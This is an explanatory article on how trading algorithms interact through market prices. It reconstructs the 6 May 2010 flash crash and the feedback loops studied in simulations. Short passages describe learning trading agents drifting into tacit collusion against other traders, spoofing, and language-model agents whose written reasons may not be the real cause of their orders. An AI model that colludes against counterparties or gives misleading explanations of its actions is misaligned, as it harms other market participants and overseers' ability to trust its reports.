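# Crashes and coordination among AI trading agents that interact through market prices

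## How can a price carry a message between trading programs?

A trading algorithm is a program that decides on or places orders in a financial market. Banks, funds and specialist trading firms use such programs to trade shares, currencies, futures and government bonds. Rival firms' programs do not communicate directly, but they all monitor the same market. When one sells, the price moves. The others detect the change and place their own orders, sometimes within milliseconds, which moves the price again.

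Regulators and researchers worry that trading programs interacting through prices can produce flash crashes and coordination. A flash crash is a large fall in price that mostly reverses within minutes and that no news about value explains. The best-known case occurred in US markets on 6 May 2010. Coordination occurs when rival programs settle into conduct that benefits all of them at the expense of other traders, although no firm planned it. Most of the real crashes on record involved programs that follow fixed, written-out rules, while what researchers know about AI trading agents, whose behaviour a model learns or generates, comes mostly from simulations.

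### The order book

Exchanges around the world, including those in Tokyo and Toronto, use a limit order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell at stated prices. *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010), a survey of the research, explains how it works. A waiting offer to buy is called a bid, and one to sell is called an ask. An incoming sale trades first against the highest bid, at that bid's price. If the sale is larger than the bid, the remainder trades against the next highest bid, and so on. If several bids have the same price, most exchanges fill the earliest first.

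Suppose three bids are waiting when a program sends an order to sell 700 shares at whatever price it can get:

| Bid price | Shares wanted before | Shares sold | Shares wanted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100.00 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 99.95 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 99.80 | 400 | 100 | 300 |

The seller receives (300 × 100.00 + 300 × 99.95 + 100 × 99.80) / 700, an average of 99.95, which is only five cents below the best bid when the order was placed. But the best bid has now fallen twenty cents to 99.80, and every other program connected to the exchange receives the new price. The change in price that an order causes is its price impact. Liquidity is the amount a trader can buy or sell at once without moving the price far, and this book had little of it below 99.95.

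The best bid could have dropped to 99.80 without a trade if traders had cancelled the higher bids, which totalled 600 shares. A program that tracks only the best bid cannot tell whether trades or cancellations caused the drop. The visible book is also incomplete. Gould and colleagues point out that it holds only the intentions traders have chosen to announce, and that many exchanges let traders show a small part of an order and hide the rest.

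Many of the waiting offers come from market makers, traders who keep offers on both sides of the book and earn the gap between them. High-frequency traders are firms whose algorithms trade very fast and very often and hold small positions briefly; many are also market makers. An execution algorithm instead splits one large order into many small ones over time. In a staff review of research, the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2014), explained that institutional orders are typically too big to execute at once without moving the price too much, and that the programs that split them should not count as high-frequency trading. The use of execution algorithms in currency markets has been rising, according to *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a report from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

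*The "double" square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues, 2025) studies Tokyo Stock Exchange records from 2012 to 2018 that, unlike ordinary market data, include an identifier for each trader. Traders who switched between buying and selling within a single session typically made up around 8% of those active but sent 50% to 60% of the volume that traded on arrival. In the most liquid shares, the orders waiting at the best price typically amounted to about 0.01% of a day's volume. An investor who wants to sell 1% of a day's volume therefore needs roughly a hundred times what is on offer there, which is why execution algorithms exist.

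Maitrier and colleagues also note that market makers try to keep their holdings near zero, so only slower investors can keep buying from a large, persistent seller for long. This matters for crashes because a market can look liquid on an ordinary day but have very little capacity to absorb sustained selling. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) similarly reports that, across the whole market, algorithms have improved many measures of liquidity in normal conditions, but some studies find that certain types make periods of stress worse.

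### From tin to order flow

Economists described prices as carrying information long before anyone automated trading. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how an economy can use knowledge that nobody holds in full. In his example, tin becomes scarcer because a new use for it appears or a source of supply disappears. The price rises, and thousands of users economise without knowing which happened. Hayek thought it "very significant" that the cause does not matter to them. He considered it more than a metaphor to call the price system "a system of telecommunications".

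A manufacturer of tin cans can ignore why the price of tin changed, but a trader usually needs to know why a price moved. A trader can't tell from a large sell order alone whether the seller has learned that the company is in trouble, in which case the shares are worth less, or is a pension fund that needs cash, in which case their value hasn't changed.

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, turned this problem into a model that economists still start from. It has three kinds of trader. An insider knows what the asset will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random, for reasons unconnected with value. Market makers see only the net order flow, that is, the insider's order and the noise traders' orders added together, and they set the price equal to their best estimate of value given that total. The insider knows that buying pushes the price up, and so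 holds back. In the one-round version the equilibrium price is

p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

where p₀ is the value everyone expected beforehand, x is the insider's order, u is the noise traders' order, and λ is half the standard deviation of the asset's value divided by the standard deviation of noise trading. The price moves in proportion to net order flow. When market makers have more to fear from the insider's knowledge, λ is larger; when there is more random trading for the insider to hide in, it is smaller.

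Suppose everyone expects a share to be worth $100, with a standard deviation of $2, and noise trading has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Then λ is ½ × 2 / 1,000, or $0.001 a share, so net buying of 1,000 shares raises the price by $1. If the insider knows the true value is $103, the best order is 1/(2λ) = 500 shares for each dollar of mispricing, or 1,500 shares. If the noise traders sell 300 shares, market makers see net buying of 1,200 and set the price at $101.20.

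If the true value is instead $100, the insider has no reason to trade, but the noise traders might happen to buy 1,200. The market makers would again see 1,200 and set the price at $101.20. The price moved towards the true value in the first case and moves away from it in this one, but nobody could tell the two cases apart from the price or the order flow.

Kyle's model is theoretical, with no order book or trading programs, and its linear relation between order flow and price follows from its assumptions. A nearly linear relation also appears in real markets over short intervals. *The price impact of order book events* (Cont, Kukanov and Stoikov, 2010) examined 50 US stocks in April 2010 and combined the new orders, trades and cancellations at the best bid and ask in each ten-second window into one net figure. That figure had a linear relation to price changes and explained about 65% of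 their variation on average. The slope was inversely proportional to the depth of the book, the number of shares waiting at those prices, so with half as many shares waiting, the same selling moves the price about twice as far.

Price impact follows a different pattern for large orders that execution algorithms split into pieces. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, measured it for every liquid share in Tokyo over eight years, using 2,299 data points. Impact grew with the square root of the order's size. The average exponent was 0.489, or 0.500 after correcting for a small bias in the method. With their average coefficient, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 8% of the share's daily volatility. An order four times as large moves it by about 17%, compared with 34% if impact were proportional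 to size.

Cont and colleagues called the square-root pattern a statistical artefact of pooling data. That is harder to maintain now that Sato and Kanazawa have found it in individual accounts, although Cont and colleagues measured everybody's orders over ten seconds, while Sato and Kanazawa measured one trader's whole programme of selling. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reports the same pattern over 178 trading days, but only in Apple shares, and its grouping of small orders was guesswork from anonymous data. Both sides agree that net selling pushes prices down.

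### A common language without speakers

Prices work somewhat like a common language for trading programs, because every program receives the same feed of prices, sizes and times. One firm's program can react to another's even if the firms have no agreement, share no code and don't know about each other.

Unlike a sentence, a price change may have no speaker and no intended meaning. A test by Maitrier and colleagues shows how little it reveals about who traded. They scrambled the record of who had sent the real Tokyo orders and assembled fictitious large orders from trades by unrelated people. The impact of these fictitious orders followed the same square-root law as that of the real ones. On average, the market had responded to the direction and volume of trading, regardless of who was behind it.

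They conclude that price impact is "mechanical" and depends little on the information behind trades, and they acknowledge that this contradicts most of the economics literature, starting with Kyle. The scrambling test may not settle the disagreement, because Kyle's market makers also cannot see who is trading and would also treat every share alike. Under either interpretation, an observer cannot tell from the price who traded or why.

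A trade also differs from a verbal message because it changes the market directly, while words have no effect until someone acts on them. The sale of 700 shares in the example used up 700 shares' worth of bids, so the next seller got a worse price whether or not any program had drawn a conclusion from the first sale. A fall in price can therefore spread even among programs that don't interpret one another's trades.

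### Leaks, bluffs and learned habits

Trading programs can leak information to each other through their trades. An investor with a large order to sell wants to keep it secret, but an execution algorithm has to keep selling, and other traders can see the run of sales. Anyone who spots it can sell before the rest of the order and buy back at a lower price. In the Tokyo data, the average gap between the pieces of an order widened from about 25 seconds for very small orders to about 150 seconds for orders of 1% of the day's volume. Maitrier and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to avoid detection by market makers.

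Traders can also send false signals deliberately by spoofing, which means placing orders they intend to cancel so that others misread supply or demand. The measure that Cont and colleagues built shows why this can work. It counts a new bid as demand, just as it counts a purchase, and in their data the best quotes changed about 40 times for every trade. A trader who wants to sell at a better price can post large bids, wait for other programs to respond to the apparent demand, sell to them and withdraw the bids. Spoofing is generally illegal in the United States, but a cancelled order is weak evidence of it because the order book does not record intent. Gould and colleagues note that many traders submit orders and cancel them immediately, often because their algorithms are probing for hidden orders.

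Coordination would also need a pattern of trading that rewards or punishes rivals. Under a price-trigger strategy, a program trades gently while prices stay near an expected level and aggressively, as punishment, when they move away from it. If two programs both use this strategy, each does better by staying gentle, and other traders get worse prices. Each program only needs to have learned, by trial and error, that aggressive trading is followed by lower profits. It doesn't need to send messages or have any concept of a rival.

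### Rules, rewards and text

Britain's market regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), defines *algorithmic trading* as trading in which a computer automatically determines things like the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. Its definition of a *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* adds fast connections to the exchange, high message rates and no human involvement in individual orders. Neither definition depends on whether the program learns, although this matters a great deal when explaining a crash or a suspicious pattern.

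A fixed-rule algorithm follows instructions written by a person, such as to sell an amount equal to 5% of the volume traded in the last minute until the order is complete. The rule may be bad, but its owner can read it and work out what it would do in a falling market.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and repeats those that earned more reward. The firm chooses the reward and the training data, but the tables or network weights that determine the program's behaviour are learned rather than written by hand. A language-model agent runs on a model trained on large amounts of text. It receives prices, news and instructions in its prompt and produces an order, often with a written reason that may not be the true cause of the order.

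*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes adaptive from non-adaptive agents, a distinction that applies across these types. Actions and market conditions change in groups of either kind, but only adaptive agents also change their strategies in response to one another. A reinforcement-learning program acquires its strategy by learning, but it counts as adaptive only if it keeps learning in the live market, and not if its owner freezes it before deployment. A language model with frozen weights is harder to classify because its orders can shift as recent trades accumulate in its prompt.

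Adaptation makes a group harder to predict. Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, reliably finds the best strategy under modest conditions when one agent learns alone. Hammond and colleagues point to results showing that when several agents use it at once, their strategies can cycle without ever settling. They add that researchers have mostly studied such dynamics in small, abstract games.

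It is hard to establish how much live trading comes from programs that learn. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that groups of advanced AI agents in charge of tasks such as trading were still relatively rare. The market data do not help much, because the Tokyo records identify accounts but not the software behind them, and an order to sell 700 shares looks the same whether a written rule, a trained network or a language model produced it.

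## What happened in US markets on 6 May 2010?

US regulators could look up which accounts had made each trade in the market where the flash crash of 6 May 2010 began. The main official report on the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published in September 2010 by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. The staff also interviewed trading firms. The program at the centre of their report followed a fixed rule.

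The crash began in a futures contract called the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. For every point the index moves, the contract gains $50 for the buyer if the index rises, or for the seller if it falls. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. E-minis trade only on an electronic exchange run by CME Group, a Chicago company. Investors can also trade the whole index through SPY, a fund whose shares trade on stock exchanges and whose price normally moves with the E-mini's.

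### A thin market by early afternoon

The day began with bad news about government debt in Europe, and the cost of insuring against a Greek default rose. At about 1 p.m. New York time, the euro started to fall sharply against the dollar and the yen. Around the same time, the New York Stock Exchange's automatic pauses in individual shares became much more frequent than usual.

By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index of leading shares was down about 2.5%, and the VIX, a measure of how much traders expect the S&P 500 to swing, had risen 22.5% since the opening. Liquidity had also shrunk. Orders waiting to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion, and those waiting to buy SPY from about $275 million to $220 million. If price impact in E-minis depends on the depth of the order book as Cont and colleagues found it does in shares, a sale at 2:30 would have moved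 the price a little more than twice as far as the same sale in the early morning.

### A sale that followed volume

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. It owned a large portfolio of shares, and its short position in the futures would gain value if those shares fell. The regulators did not name the company, but Mother Jones (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial, of Kansas.

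An investor with an order this large can pay an intermediary to take it on, enter the orders by hand, or use an execution algorithm. The company chose an algorithm and set it to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The program had no minimum price and no minimum time over which to spread the order. If 10,000 contracts had traded in the last minute, it would aim to sell 900 in the next, and more if volume rose. The New York Times reported that Barclays Capital had supplied the program and that Waddell & Reed had chosen its settings (story reproduced on a personal blog, Can Turtles Fly, *Flash Crash report released*, 2010).

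In the previous twelve months, only two sales by a single trader in one day had been as large, and the same company had made one of them. For that earlier sale, it combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it completed the whole sale in about 20 minutes.

A rule that sells faster as volume rises makes sense if heavy trading means many buyers are available. It fails when traders are creating the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, because the program then sells faster even though no new investor has arrived to buy.

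### The fall in E-minis

The CFTC and SEC staff identified three groups that initially absorbed the selling. High-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries bought some of it, and so did "fundamental" buyers, investors who wanted to hold the position for longer. The rest went to arbitrageurs, who profit when closely related assets trade at different prices. They bought E-minis and simultaneously sold SPY or shares in the companies in the index. These trades eased the selling pressure on futures but pushed share prices down.

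High-frequency traders had built up about 3,300 contracts, and as a group they typically held no more than three to four thousand in either direction. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they aggressively sold about 2,000 of these. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in all, more than a third of the total volume. The fund company's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold. E-minis and SPY each fell by about 3% in those four minutes.

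High-frequency traders then began to buy contracts and quickly resell them to one another, which the staff compared to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The value of orders waiting to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price fell another 1.7% in about 15 seconds to its low for the day, 1,056.

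At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, and the exchange's Stop Logic stopped trading for five seconds. Stop Logic is a circuit breaker, which pauses trading automatically after a large price move. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Flash Crash* that the exchange built it to prevent cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to trade once the price reaches a set level. Stop Logic blocked trades that would have moved the E-mini's price more than six index points beyond a reference level. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but not trade. An auction then set a new starting price.

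Selling pressure eased during those five seconds and more buyers appeared. The price steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, then rose, and by 3:08 p.m. it was nearly back to its level before the fall. The fund company's program continued until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes, during the recovery. That was roughly two and a half times its average rate before the pause.

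### The spread to shares and funds

The second part of the crash began at about 2:45 p.m., in individual shares and in exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell had set their systems to stop trading if prices moved past a set limit. The sudden fall in the index triggered those stops.

People at each firm then had to decide whether to resume trading. They told CFTC and SEC staff that they had wondered whether the prices came from faulty data, whether the exchanges might later cancel one side of their trades and leave them with unwanted positions, and whether their systems could handle the volume. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew completely, while others offered to trade smaller amounts or at worse prices. Those that went back to trading by hand could follow only some of their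 usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

Meanwhile, more sell orders were arriving at the exchanges. Some firms that usually fill small investors' orders from their own holdings sent most or all of those orders to the exchanges. Falling prices also triggered many small investors' stop-loss orders to sell. Some shares and funds kept falling even as E-minis and SPY recovered.

When the ordinary bids ran out, sell orders reached "stub quotes", placeholder offers that nobody expected to trade. Market makers had to keep offers to both buy and sell in the book at all times, and one that did not want to trade could meet this requirement with a stub quote, such as an offer to buy at one cent or to sell at $100,000.

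Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., about 2 billion shares worth more than $56 billion changed hands. More than 98% of them traded within 10% of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 stocks and funds, took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. After the close, the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, cancelled all of those trades under their rules for clear errors. The main indices finished the day about 3% lower.

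### What the account records show about high-frequency traders

CME Group gives the CFTC confidential E-mini trading records that, like the Tokyo data, identify the account behind each trade. Kirilenko, Kyle and their two co-authors, who had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, analysed the records from 3 to 6 May 2010.

The record covers every account and every regular trade during stock-market hours, timed to the nearest second. Order-level data would also include every order, change and cancellation, and identify the trader behind each. So the record can show who sold as the price fell, but not who withdrew bids before they were filled.

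Kirilenko and colleagues sorted the accounts by how they traded. An account was an intermediary if, on at least one of the three days before the crash, it avoided building a large position in one direction and kept returning towards its usual holdings. They labelled the intermediaries with a markedly larger share of trading High Frequency Traders and the others Market Makers, although nobody in the E-mini market was formally required to keep offering prices. Each account kept its label on 6 May however it traded that day, so comparing its trading before and during the crash could reveal whether an intermediary had abandoned its usual behaviour.

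The intermediaries' combined net holdings did not exceed 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, while the fund company wanted to sell 75,000. This fits economic theories in which selling alone can cause a crash, because once a wave of selling exceeds what market makers are willing to hold, they buy more only at a much lower price.

Both groups of intermediaries added to their holdings as prices fell. From second to second, however, Market Makers tended to buy when the price dropped and sell when it rose, as traditional market makers do, while High Frequency Traders tended to do the opposite.

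On the three earlier days, when High Frequency Traders were net buyers in one second, the price usually rose in the next, and it stayed higher over the following 20 seconds. These traders bought a disproportionate share of the last contracts on offer at the best price, just before the price went up. They also supplied a disproportionate share of the first contracts to trade at the new price. Suppose only 50 contracts remain for sale at 1,100.00. A fast trader buys them, and by the time slower traders arrive, it is offering contracts at 1,100.25. When prices are falling, the equivalent is to sell to the last bidders before their bids disappear.

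During the crash, the relation between holdings and prices changed for Market Makers but not for High Frequency Traders. Kirilenko and colleagues therefore found no sign that High Frequency Traders, as a group, began trading differently when prices fell. In a 2014 version of their paper, they concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of slower participants.

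Programs that followed fixed rules would be expected to produce an unchanged pattern, although these records, like Tokyo's, don't show the software. The result describes firms as a group, so individual firms may have behaved differently. It also doesn't independently confirm the official account of the futures crash, because the CFTC and SEC staff had relied partly on an early version of the same analysis.

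### Did the large sale trigger the crash?

CME Group (2010) objected the day after the regulators published their findings. It argued that the fund company's orders were a legitimate hedge, that the program entered them in small quantities, and that other traders did not know the total size. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day. The company accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when the market fell most steeply. It did more than half of its selling while the market was rising.

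CME Group had an interest in the answer because its exchange hosted the trading. The same statement said its markets had functioned properly all day. Still, its figures are consistent with the regulators'. The selling company had about 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts left to sell when the price turned, which is more than half. The volume rule might also explain why the company's share of sales was below 5% when the target was 9%. The program set its sales using the previous minute's volume, so if volume doubled the next minute, 9% of the old figure would be only 4.5% of the new one.

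The size of the order cannot explain the fall. Under Sato and Kanazawa's relation for shares in Tokyo, an order for 1.3% of a day's volume would move the price by about 9% of a day's volatility. Even if E-minis had typically moved by 3% a day, the order would have moved them by less than 0.3%, but they fell by more than 5%. The relation is an average over many orders in another market, but the gap is so large that the thin order book, the speed of the sale or other traders' reactions must have mattered a great deal.

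The low share of sales in the last minutes doesn't rule out the company's program as a cause. When CME Group's window opened at about 2:42 p.m., the program had been selling for nearly ten minutes, and the high-frequency traders had already bought about as much as they usually hold. The CFTC and SEC staff calculated that between 2:32 and 2:45 fundamental sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net, while fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. Without the program's 35,000, the remaining sellers would have sold about 45,000, which is less than the buyers bought. This comparison is rough, since some of those buyers presumably came because the price had fallen, but it suggests that the program's sale was large compared with what the market could absorb at that moment.

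Nanex, a market-data company, raised a different objection, arguing that the fund company never sent orders that would trade immediately against waiting bids. If so, the program only posted offers to sell, and other traders chose when to accept them. But Menkveld and Yueshen, two finance researchers who studied the fund company's trading, found that half of its sell orders were limit orders, which set a lowest price, and half were market orders, which accept the best price available. If they are right, the program pushed the price down directly. Posted offers alone can also lower a price, and spoofers rely on this effect.

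CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". He described a market already short of buyers that went into shock when the large sale came. Easley and colleagues later reported that VPIN, a proposed warning measure, had been abnormal for hours before the crash, which also suggests that the market was already weak. The US government later alleged that spoofing by another trader, Navinder Sarao, had contributed. The best-supported reading is that the sale was an important cause in an already fragile market. It is unknown whether the market would have crashed that afternoon without the sale.

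### Broken links between markets

*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) proposes that the price collapsed because arbitrage between markets broke down. While arbitrageurs are active, someone selling E-minis can indirectly reach buyers of SPY and of the shares in the index. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller can reach only those bidding for E-minis, and the same order costs far more to complete.

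The regulators' figures offer some support for this. When the exchange paused trading, the orders waiting to buy SPY were equivalent to about 1,200 E-minis, more than the buy orders left in the E-mini book. SPY still had about a quarter of its morning depth, while E-minis had less than 1%. If arbitrageurs had bought E-minis and sold SPY, they could have roughly doubled the demand available to E-mini sellers.

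Menkveld and Yueshen add in an article for INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that share prices on different exchanges had moved out of line just before the crash, and that the first shares affected were also the first to crash. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, and they call their evidence "suggestive". Prices in a share that is already in trouble may move so fast that arbitrage becomes too risky, in which case the broken link would be a symptom.

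Their explanation seems to contradict the official one, in which arbitrageurs spread the selling from futures to shares, but both could be right about different moments. High-frequency traders and other intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so most of the 30,000 that fundamental buyers did not take must have gone to others, presumably mostly arbitrageurs, who must have been active for much of the fall. Arbitrage firms also told the regulators in interviews that they were still buying E-minis and selling shares or SPY as the low approached. But the CFTC and SEC staff acknowledged that prices in the final seconds may have moved so fast that arbitrageurs were unable or unwilling to buy enough.

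The official sequence of events, the sizes and the warning that high volume can coexist with very little liquidity have held up well. The objections do not overturn the account of how high-frequency traders bought, reached their usual limits and sold, but they do weaken the simpler story, common in news coverage, that one badly configured program caused the crash.

### Programs and people

Some steps were automatic reactions to prices or volume, while others depended on someone's judgement, either in advance or on the spot.

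| Step | What prompted it | Program or person |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an algorithm with no price limit | Wish to hedge a share portfolio | People at the fund company |
| Selling faster from about 2:41 | Rising volume | The company's program |
| High-frequency traders selling and trading among themselves | Apparently full holdings and falling prices | Programs, whose rules are not public |
| Buying E-minis while selling shares | Price gaps between markets | Firms' arbitrage strategies; how far people intervened is unclear |
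| Five-second pause in E-minis | Expected price move beyond a limit | The exchange's program |
| Share-trading systems stopping | Price moves beyond preset limits | The firms' programs |
| Staying out, or returning with worse offers | Doubts about data, risk and unknown news | People at the firms |
| Stop-loss sales | Price falling to a chosen level | Automatic, on investors' earlier instructions |
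| Trades at a penny or $100,000 | No ordinary offers left | Exchange systems, matching orders against stub quotes |
| Cancelling trades after the close | Prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 | People at the exchanges and the brokers' regulator |

The last plunge in E-minis took about 15 seconds, which left people almost no time to understand it, let alone intervene. Shares, by contrast, hit their worst prices over the following minutes, when the programs that normally supplied bids had stopped and many of the people in charge of them had decided not to restart them.

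## Which feedback loops turn a sale into a crash?

A sale as large as the fund company's on 6 May 2010 should, by itself, have caused only a small fraction of that day's fall in the price of E-minis. Feedback loops, in which a fall in price causes trades that push the price down further, could account for the rest. Several loops can run at once, and trading records rarely show how much each contributed, so researchers study them in agent-based models. These are simulated markets in which many simple programs trade with one another under rules the researchers write. The results therefore apply to fixed-rule trading algorithms, and only indirectly to AI trading agents.

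### How a small fall multiplies

Suppose a first sale lowers the price by d, and each unit of fall triggers sales that lower it by a further g. The first fall, d, leads to a second of gd, which leads to a third of g²d, and so on. If g is below 1, the total fall is

d + gd + g²d + … = d / (1 − g)

If a first sale lowers the price by 1% and g is 0.5, the later falls are 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the total is 2%. If g is 0.9, the total is 10%. Small changes in g have a large effect when it is near 1. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 20%.

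When g equals 1, every round is as large as the first and the sum has no limit. Above 1, each round is larger than the one before. With g at 1.1, the first ten rounds turn a 1% fall into one of almost 16%, and the formula d/(1 − g) no longer applies. A real price cannot fall forever, so something outside the loop has to stop the fall. Sellers may run out of assets to sell, buyers may arrive, or the exchange may pause trading.

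*Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (Bayraktar and Munk, 2017) shows mathematically how traders could reach this runaway state by mistake. Each trader in the model estimates how far its own trades move the price and attributes all other changes to random noise and a steady trend. If the traders underestimate their combined impact, they can mistake the effect of their own selling for a downward trend and sell faster. In some cases, a large enough underestimate sends the price down without limit in a finite time.

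They also cite an estimate that, at the peak of the crash on 6 May 2010, 95% of trading was a reaction to other trading. If so, each trade made for an outside reason led to about 20 trades in total, since 1/(1 − 0.95) is 20. The estimate covers the number of trades, not how far prices fell.

The formula is only a first approximation, partly because g changes during a crash. The value of g is the amount traders sell for each unit the price falls, multiplied by how far the price falls for each unit they sell. The second quantity depends on the depth of the order book, so if half the bids disappear, g roughly doubles. When g is 0.45, an initial fall grows to 1.8 times its size. If g then doubles to 0.9, the fall grows to ten times its initial size, even though traders still sell the same amount for each unit the price falls.

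The formula also leaves out buyers and time. Suppose each unit of fall attracts purchases that raise the price by 0.4 units. If g is 0.9, this reduces it to a net 0.5, so the initial fall doubles instead of growing tenfold. But those buyers have to arrive while the loop is running. Without them, the loop takes 22 rounds to complete nine-tenths of the total fall. If a round takes a minute, investors have more than 20 minutes to notice that the price is low. If it takes a tenth of a second, they have about two seconds, and most of their buying will come after the fall, when it helps the price recover.

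The main loops differ in who acts and what they react to:

| Loop | Who acts | Signal | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling tied to volume | Execution algorithms | Recent trading volume | They sell faster when others trade more |
| Inventory limits | Market makers and high-frequency traders | Their own holdings reach a limit | They stop buying and start selling |
| Withdrawn offers | Market makers | Rapid price moves or one-sided orders | Each sale moves the price further |
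| Stop-loss and trend-following orders | Investors and momentum traders | The price reaches a set level or has been falling | They sell into the fall |
| Arbitrage | Arbitrageurs | A price gap between linked markets | They buy in the fallen market and sell in the other |
| Forced sales | Funds that trade with borrowed money | Losses shrink their capital | They sell everything they own, including assets that had not fallen |

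### Selling tied to volume

When a program aims to sell 9% of recent volume, as the fund company's did, the feedback loop depends on how many further trades each sale triggers.

Suppose other traders would trade 10,000 contracts a minute without the program. If each contract the program sells changes hands only once, volume settles at 10,000/(1 − 0.09), or about 11,000 a minute, and the program sells about 990 of those. If intermediaries resell each one so that it changes hands five times, volume settles at 10,000/(1 − 5 × 0.09), or about 18,200, and the program sells about 1,640. If each one changes hands twelve times, volume and the program's sales keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell.

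Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018), in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, tested when such a seller causes a crash, which they defined as a fall of 5% within five minutes. Their simulated traders followed simple rules modelled on the behaviour of real accounts on 6 May 2010. The study ran 100 simulations for each of 77 combinations of order size and time between orders. Crashes became more likely as orders grew larger or more frequent. For each interval between orders, crashes almost never happened below a certain order size.

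Two sellers placing equal orders at the same rate have the same effect as one seller placing them twice as often. Two firms could therefore cause a crash together even if each sells at a rate that would be safe alone.

*High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2024) found that selling more slowly also made crashes shallower, but only below a certain rate. The paper simulated the E-mini market in steps of a tenth of a second, with market makers, noise traders, two kinds of trend follower, and "fundamental" traders, who buy when the price is below their estimate of value and sell when it is above. It then added a seller with 120,000 contracts that followed the same volume rule as the real fund company's program.

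In this model, the typical crash became deeper as the seller's target rose to about 5% of volume, then barely changed, so cutting the target from 9% to 5% would have made little difference. The seller had a fixed amount to sell, and once the price was low enough, fundamental traders were willing to buy all of it. Paulin and his co-authors measured how often crashes happened, not how deep they were, so their result is compatible with this one.

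### Inventory limits

A market maker that has bought as much as it is willing to hold stops buying, and may also sell to reduce its risk. If other market makers buy what it sells, they move closer to their own limits.

In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, a market maker whose holdings reach their limit cancels its offers and sells at whatever price it can get until its holdings are back at a safe level. It then stays out of the market for a while.

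The large seller started at 2:30 p.m. For nearly 11 minutes, market makers bought most of what it sold, and the price fell by 2.6%. At 2:40:50, many of them passed their limits and began selling to those still buying, which then reached their own limits. The price fell by more than 4% in the next 90 seconds, and for a time the order book contained no bids. The price recovered when fundamental traders' demand exceeded the remaining sales.

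With higher limits, market makers could absorb more of the original sale, but those that still reached their limits had more to unload. Crashes were deepest when each market maker's limit was about 8,000 contracts. With no limits, there would be no crash.

Gao and colleagues suggest that regulators could impose limits on high-frequency market makers. Tighter limits would help only if market makers' actual limits are below the level at which crashes are deepest, which the researchers assume but did not measure. The figure of 8,000 also does not apply to real markets, because all intermediaries together held no more than 6,000 contracts on 6 May.

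The simulation shows that inventory limits could produce a crash like the one on 6 May 2010, but not that they did. The simulated crash looks very much like the real one, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers adjusted the seller's behaviour, the inventory limits and the speed of fundamental traders until the model produced a realistic crash. They had already fitted most of the model to trading that morning, before the crash. The simulated seller also had 45,000 more contracts than the real one.

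### Withdrawn offers and automatic selling

Market makers can also withdraw long before they reach their limits. As in Kyle's model, they cannot tell whether a large sale comes from someone who knows the asset is worth less. If it does, a market maker that leaves its bids in place will buy just before the price falls further. Economists call this risk "adverse selection". To protect itself, a market maker can lower its bids, offer to buy less, or widen the gap between its bid and ask. Any of these makes the next sale lower the price more.

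Bayraktar and Munk cite an estimate that vanishing offers may have contributed to 38% of very brief crashes in US shares between 2006 and 2011. Most traders who supply liquidity today have no formal duty to keep doing so.

Other traders sell automatically when prices fall. Some have placed stop-loss orders, as many small investors had on 6 May. Momentum traders sell because they expect a falling price to keep falling. To keep their risk balanced, dealers who have sold options (contracts whose value depends on an asset's price) may have to sell the asset as its price falls.

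Stop-loss orders can make g change abruptly. Suppose a sale of 1,000 contracts lowers the price by one point, and investors have placed stop-loss orders for 300 contracts at each point below the current price. Then g is 0.3, and a small fall soon stops. But if investors have placed orders for 2,000 contracts at a round number, a fall to that number triggers sales that lower the price by two more points. A market can therefore absorb many small falls and still crash after a slightly larger one.

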